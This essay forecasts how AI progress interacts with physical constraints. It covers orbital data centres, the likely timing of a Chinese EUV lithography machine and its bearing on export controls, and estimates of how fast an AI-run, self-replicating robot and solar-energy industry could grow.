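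The effect of orbital data centres on the pace of AI depends on whether power or chips are the bottleneck. If companies can buy enough of both, moving to orbit helps only if it is cheaper. In Forethought's best case, with launches at $50 a kilogram, the same money buys 21 per cent more computing in orbit than on the ground. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that equals about six weeks of progress. At $100 a kilogram, the gain is about 11 days.

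Data centres in orbit would be worth more if chips were sitting unused for lack of electricity. Patrick Bowen, whose company Neurophos develops optical processors, told TechTarget that the industry is close to this point and that satellites need only be faster to deploy, not cheaper. Forethought, like Ostrovsky, doubts that electricity is a hard limit, because companies can pay more to generate their own.

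Whether launches or chips limit computing in orbit depends on how quickly Starship develops. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX launches 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031, a small fraction of what companies will have built on the ground, so launches are the limit. In its fast scenario, 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030, about as much as forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by then. If chipmakers could supply both, total computing power would double, which is equivalent to about five months of growth at the fivefold rate, but the gain would apply only to work that satellites can do. Filling 100 gigawatts of satellites would take about $2.6 trillion of computing hardware, however. Forethought thinks that chip production is more likely than launch capacity to be the limit by then, in which case most of the chips sent into orbit would otherwise have gone to data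 centres on the ground.

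## A Chinese EUV machine: when a rival could copy a technology that works

The makers of all leading AI chips depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls have kept them out of China since 2019. ASML's customers have used them for years, so the technology is known to work. It is uncertain when China could build its own machine and make chips with it in quantity.

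### How the machine prints a chip

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. Chemicals then wash away part of the coating, leaving a stencil for the next step. An EUV machine works like this:

1. Droplets of molten tin fly through a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second.
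2. A laser hits each droplet and turns it into a plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
3. Mirrors collect this light and direct it to the mask, a patterned mirror that carries the design of one layer.
4. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.
5. A moving stage carries the wafer under the light and lines up each new layer with the ones below to within a few nanometres.

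Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror takes months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), and even the best reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. After 11 reflections, only about 2 per cent is left (0.7¹¹), so the source has to be very bright.

Engineers accept these difficulties because a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The smallest half-pitch, which is half the distance between one line and the next, is

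half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus, and k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. ASML's standard EUV machines have an NA of 0.33 and print a half-pitch of 13 nanometres, according to *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026). The previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, uses 193-nanometre light, with a layer of water above the wafer that raises the NA to 1.35. Its limit is 36 nanometres. (Names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels for generations of manufacturing process and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

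An EUV machine costs over 300 million euros and has more than 100,000 components. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes how ASML became the only seller. Intel, TSMC and Samsung, its main customers, invested in the company during more than a decade of unprofitable development, while its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon failed to produce a commercial machine. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, and owns 24.9 per cent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors. It contractually bars core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else.

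### A prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes in the project. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made working chips. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had built it with parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. About 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them.

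The government's target was working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Both dates are for a few working chips, which can come years before volume production. AMD and IBM made a test chip with one EUV-printed layer in 2008, 11 years before chipmakers used EUV in volume.

The prototype had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The news since then has mostly been about light sources. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a source that it says delivers over 15 watts, runs for more than 100 hours and uses 90 per cent domestic parts. The company's staff expect series production to take another three to five years, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). In November a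 second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million. Its prototype source can help inspect chips and test photoresists, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), but it is far from a complete machine.

The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese teams are developing EUV light sources | patents, a public exhibit, research results | strong |
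| The Shenzhen prototype makes EUV light | two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters | fairly good, but later articles mostly repeat Reuters |
| Working chips by 2028 or 2030 | the same people and others close to the project | fair evidence of what the project intends, weak as a forecast |
| Langdao Silex's source exceeds 15 watts | the company's own figures | plausible, and modest enough to believe |
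| One of ASML's EUV machines has reached China | a suspicion of the US Commerce Department | unproven |
| Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026 | Chinese media in March 2025 | no primary source ever confirmed it |

*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department told ASML of its suspicion in June. Six months earlier, ASML had told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Even a complete machine would not come with the suppliers and experience needed to make another.

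The people who comment in public also have interests. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts funding (Jo 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Western suppliers have reason to reassure investors. The head of Zeiss, one of these suppliers, puts China about 15 years behind in EUV, according to Rahmoune (2026), *Machine EUV*.

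ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chipmaking was 10 to 15 years behind, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He gave the same range in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* quotes him blaming the lag on the export ban, so he was describing a gap in chipmaking, not predicting when a Chinese machine would be ready.

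### What ASML's history implies

ASML is the only company that has ever finished this job, so it is the whole reference class. It built its first working prototype in 2001, and chipmakers put its machines into volume production in 2019, 18 years later. If China works s times as fast from its 2025 prototype, it gets there in

2025 + 18 / s

which is 2043 at ASML's pace, 2034 at twice that pace and 2031 at three times.

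AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used two other starting points. It matched the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC used EUV for its 5 nm process in 2020. It also took the 23 years from the start of an American industry programme in 1997 to that process, and added them to 2015 and 2021, two possible start dates for China's effort.

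| Interval in ASML's history | Same pace | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prototype to volume chips (18 years) | 2043 | 2034 | 2031 |
| Demonstration machines to 5 nm chips (12–14 years) | 2037–2039 | 2031–2032 | 2029–2030 |
| Start of development to 5 nm chips (23 years) | 2038–2044 | 2027–2033 | 2023–2029 |

The first column of the lower two rows gives AI Futures Project's forecast. The faster columns apply the same speed-ups as in the first row, and the last row provides a rough check on them. If China had started in 2015 and moved three times as fast as ASML, it would have reached volume production in 2023. At twice ASML's pace, it would get there next year, which nobody expects. Either China has been moving less than twice as fast as ASML, or its serious effort began after 2015.

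Matching the prototype to the machines of 2006 also seems generous. Those machines went to research centres and printed wafers, while the Shenzhen prototype, as far as anyone has reported, has only generated light. Matching it to 2001 is safer. The larger weakness is that the reference class includes only a successful case. Nikon and Canon had decades of experience in lithography and never produced a commercial EUV machine, so a forecaster who included them would have to allow for a Chinese failure too.

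Most other forecasts expect slow progress. The bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to have EUV machines within a decade and compares the country's current abilities with ASML's in about 2004, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told The Star that a one-off demonstration was possible but that high-volume manufacturing within ten years was unlikely (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026). Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV machines by 2030. His forecast may not be much faster than the others, because, as AI Futures Project points out, "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's machines from 2006 to 2019.

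### Reasons to expect a faster or slower copy

China knows which design works, so it can skip experiments such as ASML's use of xenon before it settled on tin. But this saves time mainly in the early years. ASML had a full prototype in 2010 and still needed about a decade to make the design powerful and reliable enough for TSMC's 5 nm process. China still has most of that work to do.

Experienced recruits could help more with this later stage, because much of what they know was never written down. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans, and China has offered foreign-trained experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. In an earlier case, Liang Mong Song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him turned SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, into a global competitor.

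Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle either. The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. Chinese suppliers can also count on state support and enormous demand for AI chips, whereas ASML's suppliers had to worry about whether EUV would ever be profitable.

The reasons for delay are more specific, and they show up when the machine is divided into parts.

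| Part | Best reported Chinese result | What volume production takes |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the light source | about 100 W at Harbin Institute of Technology | over 125 W in 2018, about 600 W now |
| Laser energy turned into EUV light | 3.42% | about 5.5% |
| Mirrors | good enough to run the prototype, but still needing much refinement | mirrors like those Zeiss supplies only to ASML |
| Photoresist | domestic makers have under 1% of the market even for older DUV types | a reliable supply of EUV types |
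| Speed and alignment | no published figures, even for the new DUV machines | 330 wafers an hour and 2.5 nm on ASML's best DUV machines |

The two results for light sources come from different teams using different methods, so no Chinese source is known to combine them. The 3.42 per cent efficiency comes from a team led by Lin Nan, who used to head light-source technology at ASML. At that efficiency, a machine needs 1.6 times the laser power for the same light. This gap may close soon, since researchers elsewhere publish their improvements. *40% boost in extreme ultraviolet conversion efficiency* (2026), for example, describes one that uses two laser beams at once. Langdao Silex's 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt source to deliver the same dose of light to a wafer.

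The mirrors look harder, because Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines, and China has no equivalent of Zeiss, which was already a world leader before EUV. A shortage of one part can also delay whole machines. China's new DUV machines still need Japanese components, and late deliveries have limited output to about five machines this year.

Machines improve fastest when engineers can study the faults on thousands of real wafers. TSMC's head of EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to work this closely with domestic toolmakers, because an inferior machine lowers their yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC has now begun testing a domestic DUV machine. If it uses many of them in regular production, that will be better evidence of progress than another light source shown at a trade fair.

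Moving twice as fast as ASML did therefore seems possible but demanding, and moving three times as fast would require the mirrors, the supply chain and the yields all to go well at once. The mid-2030s are a reasonable early estimate for volume production, but the 2040s are quite possible.

### Making advanced chips with older machines

China already makes advanced chips without EUV. If a layer is too fine for one DUV exposure, the chipmaker can split it into several coarser patterns and print them one after another, slightly offset. With this method, called multiple patterning, SMIC made a 7 nm-class phone chip for Huawei in 2023 and has since come closer to the density of 5 nm chips.

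Every extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of misalignment. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack gives the industry's rule of thumb that three immersion exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more.

The errors accumulate quickly. Suppose that each exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips and that a design has ten fine layers. With one exposure per layer, 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, of the chips survive. With four exposures per layer, 0.99⁴⁰, or 67 per cent, survive. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put real yields with this approach at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. Halving the yield doubles the cost of each working chip. Designers may also leave more space around small features to tolerate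 misalignment, and if that makes the chip a quarter larger, the cost rises to 2.5 times the original.

A government can subsidise that cost, but the progress it can buy this way is limited. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. TSMC has moved on to 2 nm.

China also depends on ASML for the DUV machines themselves. By one estimate, China has at least 340 of them. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, plans to build about 20 DUV machines in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year. UBS expects Chinese immersion machines to reach high-volume production in two to five years. AI Futures Project's date is later, around 2035, because it counts only machines that can make 7 nm chips at commercial scale.

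The effect on AI computing is already large. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. Their capacity would still grow about 2.6-fold over those two years if Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold a year. The percentages also understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, which can rent foreign chips in data centres abroad and buy some American ones.

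### Other ways to make the light

Instead of copying ASML's tin source, China could try to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, by sending electrons through magnets. Researchers at Tsinghua University are working on a version called steady-state microbunching, in which electrons circle in tight bunches so that their light adds up. It would need a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* (2026) explores even shorter wavelengths with a free-electron laser, another kind of accelerator source. In America, xLight wants to send light from such a laser into ASML's machines.

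A brighter source could replace the light that poor mirrors lose, but it would not correct blurred patterns. The machine would still need the mask, the stage and the photoresist. Simpler optics could also help. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* proposes two mirrors between mask and wafer instead of the usual six. If each mirror reflects 70 per cent of the light, removing four would let through about four times as much.

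X-ray lithography uses even shorter wavelengths. Engineers explored it in the 1990s, and an American company, Substrate, is now trying it. None of these methods has produced commercial chips, so they add a small chance of a surprisingly early success but don't change the most likely dates.

### What the date means for export controls

A Chinese EUV machine would weaken America's ability to limit China's share of computing power, but China would not close the gap in its first year of volume production. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, nearly 190 in three years. If China started volume production in 2034, built five EUV machines that year and 20 the next, as it plans to do with DUV, and then doubled output every year, its total would not pass 190 until 2038.

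The value of the controls therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, as one Metaculus forecast predicts, EUV controls will probably hold until then even if China moves three times as fast as ASML did, because a machine that enters production in 2031 would have little effect within a year. If AGI arrives in 2050, China will probably have had time to catch up, and whether the controls made it catch up sooner matters more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly argues that rules enforced through chips work only while a few countries control advanced chipmaking. It also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own development.

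The present dispute is about the older DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill, would extend the controls to more DUV equipment and to repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants. Allies would have 150 days to agree to comparable rules, with a possible 90-day extension, before America imposed its own. Supporters say that AI increasingly matters to military power, and that Chinese companies now get round American controls by buying equivalent tools from allied countries (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). On 12 November three Republican committee chairmen called on Congress to pass the bill as part of the annual defence act, but in December Congress had not yet decided.

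The Dutch government objects that export decisions belong to each country and that the bill could speed up China's own industry. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, agrees on the second point, though his company has a financial interest, since it expects about a fifth of this year's sales to come from China. Fouquet prefers to keep selling older models, which keeps Chinese customers behind without forcing them to develop substitutes. *Hindustan Times* adds that foreign toolmakers use their Chinese revenue to fund the research that keeps them ahead, and that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics.

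*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites a precedent that gives the critics some support: Britain failed to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the first industrial revolution. But that is evidence about the long run, and a supporter who expects AGI within six years needs the controls to last only that long. Even on that schedule, the argument that controls backfire is stronger for DUV than for EUV, because UBS expects Chinese DUV machines in volume between 2028 and 2031. A ban that brought those machines forward by two years could increase China's chip supply before 2032.

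Some restrictions would also take effect sooner than others. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), so a ban on new sales would take a long time to affect them. Without ASML's maintenance, yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months. Restricting maintenance would therefore have more effect over the next few years, but it also carries a risk. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in *Hindustan Times* expects that Aishengna would then take over the machines, hire ASML's local staff and learn from both.

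## A robot industry that builds itself: assessing technology that AI would help to develop

Most of the dates given so far, including those for a Chinese EUV machine, are based on the assumption that human engineers do the work. Since AI may take over much of that work, a forecaster has to state what she assumes about AI. If one person expects human brain emulation in 2045 and another expects it in 2100, they may agree about neuroscience and disagree only about when AI will run the laboratories.

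A robot industry that builds itself would consist of mines, power plants and factories where machines do all the work, including making more machines. It can't exist without AI that can run it, so an assessor can't estimate when it will arrive without also estimating when that AI will.

### Epoch AI's procedure

In July, Epoch AI argued that people debating the future of AI have thought hard about how capable it might become, but rarely about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. One of its examples is the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to produce near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Her forecast holds only if AI improves very quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds plausible. A shortage of capable workers must also be the main obstacle to those technologies,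 which hardly anyone has checked.

Epoch AI proposes a procedure for checking it:

1. Define one technology concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
2. State the assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

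The assessor then changes the assumptions to see how much the answer depends on them.

Epoch AI responds to the objection that people have already done this kind of assessment. It replies that most existing work forecasts economic growth, which may reveal little about when a specific technology will arrive. Other work relies on animals that multiply quickly, which are weak evidence about factories. Exploratory engineering is closer to what Epoch AI proposes. For example, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a probe design from the 1980s with a method for dismantling planets, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI wants to add an explicit assumption about AI. It answers a second objection, that the future is too uncertain, by citing the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke.

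The remaining objection is that nobody can model superintelligence. Epoch AI answers that an assessor can start with an easier case, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If those systems could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A negative result wouldn't show that more capable AI would fail. Epoch AI claims only that it would focus the debate on the abilities that matter.

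It could name one public example of the full procedure, a study of energy production by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

The study is part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He starts by assuming that AI can do all human work, using robots for physical tasks, and that all other technology is unchanged.

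*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses data from input-output tables, in which a government records what each industry buys from every other. In the paper's example, an entry for aluminium smelting might record the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel America would need in 1950. His projection came within a couple of percentage points.

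An imaginary economy that makes only one product, a general-purpose machine, shows how such tables yield a growth rate. Each dollar of output uses up inputs worth a dollars and wears out equipment worth d dollars. Producing a dollar's worth a year also requires k dollars' worth of equipment. If the owners reinvest everything that is left, the economy grows at the rate

λ = (1 − a − d) / k

If each dollar of annual output takes 40 cents of inputs, 10 cents of wear and $1 of equipment, λ is 0.5 a year. If the factories run twice as many hours, the same equipment makes twice as much, so k falls to 50 cents, wear falls to 5 cents and λ rises to 1.1. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69/λ, or about 17 months in the first case and under eight in the second.

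The real calculation covers 398 American industries and finds the mix that can grow fastest together. Economists call the growth rate of that mix the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to compute it. In that mix, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is now, and primary metals' share is 11 times.

In this calculation, the costs of robots and computers replace wages. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it earns back its price in about six weeks. For cognitive work, he uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a human brain. Plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude, but his pessimistic case raises the costs of robots and computing only tenfold, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. In reply to a reader of *The AI Industrial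 Explosion*, he accepted that a thousandfold error about computing could slow growth considerably, though he expects falling costs to remove this effect before long.

The table adds one cost at a time, with factories running around the clock as in a wartime mobilisation.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
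| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Some output consumed instead of reinvested | 0.32 | 26 months |

Binder later removed from his calculation the offices, staff lunches and drivers' cabs that exist only because people work in these industries. That raises the growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year, which means doubling in about seven months. The higher rate excludes the costs in the last three rows. When Binder includes construction delays, the rate falls to 0.88, and doubling takes nine and a half months. He still assumes that AI builds at the fastest speeds yet demonstrated and spends no time on permits.

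It also depends on fossil fuels. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If ordinary solar farms supply the energy instead, maximum growth falls to 0.48 a year, or one doubling every 17 months. Power generation becomes the bottleneck, because solar farms need about 1.6 years to generate the electricity that goes into building their replacements, while the machine-tool industry can reproduce its own tools in about a month.

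Cheap robots would also change which production methods make sense. American factories in 1947 used more workers and less machinery for the same output, so Binder's model can draw on methods from five different years. He also allows for cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, his central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in four to eight months, though he considers several of these effects quite uncertain.

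None of this requires new inventions. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would alone be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not be.

### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy already built for growth. The American economy mostly produces consumer goods and services and makes too few of the machines that make other machines. To estimate how long the economy would take to change, Binder modelled a planner who chooses the best investments across 71 sectors without letting consumption fall.

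Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors to expand, taking 2.4 years to double with round-the-clock production. If new plants take half a year to come into use and owners reinvest half of all output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder considers this broadly consistent with a 2025 study by Epoch AI, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 million to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply.

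Real investors would probably be slower than a planner who knows the best path in advance. But companies may have automated much of the economy before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. These figures are better than the maximum rate for estimating the effect on AI in the first few years.

### A power supply that pays for itself in ten days

Binder next asked how fast the energy supply could grow after decades of engineering advances. Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and much of their material protects them from the weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its successors, so he designed everything for one year of use.

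His panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron and back, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres to the factories.

The energy payback time is how long the system takes to generate the energy used to make it. One watt delivered all day is 0.0864 megajoules.

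| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.572 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.174 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The payback time depends most on how far the factories are from the panels. It would be 4.3 days if they were side by side, but 28 days if they were 3,000 kilometres apart.

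If nothing else took energy, the system could double in 10.4 × 0.69, or about seven days. But the smelters and factories that make its parts take energy to build too. An aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy that went into the cell. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have made little so far, so each panel has to carry more of their cost. Binder therefore adds a term that rises with the growth rate:

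payback time = 10.4 + 154 × λ

The payback time is 10.4 + 154λ days, where λ is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so λ × (10.4 + 154λ) = 1. This gives λ = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time it takes to build factories and process materials lengthens the doubling time to about 16 days.

These figures are less certain than those from the input-output tables. Binder makes every part as light as he can, whereas exploratory engineering usually leaves wide margins, so mistakes are more likely to lengthen the payback time than to shorten it. He partly compensates by assuming that most materials take as much energy to make as they do today, which is three to four times the physical minimum for the system as a whole. The AI model Claude estimated the size of the factories and how long they would take to build.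 With factories as heavy as today's, the system would double in 32 days, not counting delays.

Two of the components also need more development. Nobody makes the double-layer perovskite solar cells on a large scale, although the best laboratory cells convert 28 per cent of sunlight into electricity and the design needs only 25. The catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours. The battery is a smaller problem than the solar cells, because with simpler catalysts it would still return about 50 per cent of the stored energy instead of 55.

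Growth this fast could not last long. If the system started at 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, and doubled every 16 days, it would pass 100 terawatts in 40 days. By then it would have used up known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs could avoid caesium. It would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months.

### What the growth rates leave out

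The 16-day figure applies only to the power supply, and the limit for one sector is a poor guide to the limit for the whole economy. With today's technology, the same kind of calculation gives a maximum growth rate of 9 per year for the oil and gas industry but only 1.15 for the economy as a whole. If energy were free, the rate for the whole economy would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling in five and a half months. Binder's solar design would therefore remove a serious bottleneck, but faster growth would also require better ways of making everything else.

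Robots and chips are the hardest products to include, because their supply chains are long and their factories complicated. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could devote more resources to it. He added that he had not looked into this in detail, and that his transition model might hide the problem inside a larger sector.

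The reader's worry seems justified for the most advanced chips. The input-output tables describe 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume. At ASML's planned growth rate, its yearly deliveries of these machines would take more than two years to double. But factories and most robots can use older chips, so a shortage of EUV machines might slow AI more than it slows the rest of the economy.

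People might also not want such growth. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Someone answered that owners could keep reinvesting for an arms race or a project to remake the world, but the reader objected that these are special cases. Binder points out that most people are far from having everything they want, since giving everyone a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that consumed half its output would still double every 20 months.

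Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the more basic criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder did not reply there, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* already concedes much of the point. It treats the usual prediction of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, and accepts that this may be right. The criticism is fair and applies to any estimate made with Epoch AI's procedure. To get a probability, an assessor must also estimate how likely the assumed AI is to be developed, and how likely governments and owners are to let it expand industry this fast.

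Even if we assume the AI exists, Leontief's success with steel gives only limited support for such a projection, because he looked five years ahead in an economy that still worked in much the same way. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because the prediction extends models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

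### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how the growth rate might change over time.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | people following instructions from AI | a one-time increase of about 10 times |
| Autonomous robot factories | robots that can make more robots | doubling in about a year at first |
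| Nanotechnology | very small machines | doubling in days or weeks |

The first stage could begin before robots are good enough to replace people. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them in real time and coordinate whole factories. To estimate the overall gain, Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving to manual jobs. It bases the threefold figure on a comparison of the best firms with average ones, which may overstate the gain. Binder compares American factories in a similar way and attributes only about a third of the productivity gap to problems AI could fix, such as poor management.

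For the robot factories, Forethought estimated that American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. Manufacturing could therefore reproduce its capital in about two years, or in one year or less with better management and longer hours. A second method, based on a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, also gives about a year after including the cost of new factories. The appendix gives a more cautious estimate, that the first doublings would probably take a few years. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so its agreement with his series is only weak confirmation.

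Forethought also expects growth to accelerate, because robots become cheaper to make as manufacturers gain experience. It estimates that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the number of robots doubles in less than a week. If the growth rate instead doubles after every five doublings, reaching that speed takes almost ten years.

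This calculation uses learning rates from other industries because Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots. Extending those rates over 18 doublings is risky, since a single part or material that failed to get cheaper could hold back everything else. The estimate of days or weeks is based on a comparison with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. The last stage also needs nanotechnology that nobody yet knows how to build.

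### How more factories would speed up AI

A full robot industry needs AI at or near the level of AGI, so it would mostly affect how fast AI improves after AGI arrives. AI-directed human labour could help earlier, for instance by speeding up work on power plants and chip factories.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. They expect production to be the last that AI automates and the slowest to respond, because it requires building new factories. If better software is enough to drive very fast progress, AI could therefore improve enormously before the robot industry adds much; otherwise, physical production sets the pace.

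That pace might not be much faster than today's. If sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and chips improve by 40 per cent a year, the quantity of chips grows about 1.8-fold a year, which is close to doubling. The robot industry in Binder's first calculation would roughly match that rate.

AI can also grow for some time by taking a larger share of the existing economy. Raising its share of the world's electricity from roughly 1 per cent to 10 per cent would give it as much power as a tenfold increase in the world's supply with its share unchanged. A robot industry becomes more important once AI has taken most of the power and factory capacity that other users can spare. Growth could then continue towards the limit set by sunlight on Earth, which Forethought put at about 100,000 times production in early 2025.

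| Doubling time of chip and power production | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.15 | 33 years |
| 1 year | 0.30 | 17 years |
| 4 months | 0.90 | 5.5 years |

For production alone to keep training computation growing at its recent rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, companies would have to double their output of chips and power about every five months. Binder's central range includes that speed for the economy as a whole, but only after the transition and only if chip factories can keep up.

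### Competition between states

Rivalry is the main reason to think someone would choose rapid growth. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, after two years the first has about twice the production of the second, and much of that production could be weapons. Binder also expects bans to be hard to maintain, because a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. Even an agreement between America and China, he argues, would have to cover every other country able to obtain the technology. This shows only that restraint would be difficult, and governments that feared losing control of AI, or being attacked by a rival that was falling behind, would still have reasons to slow down.

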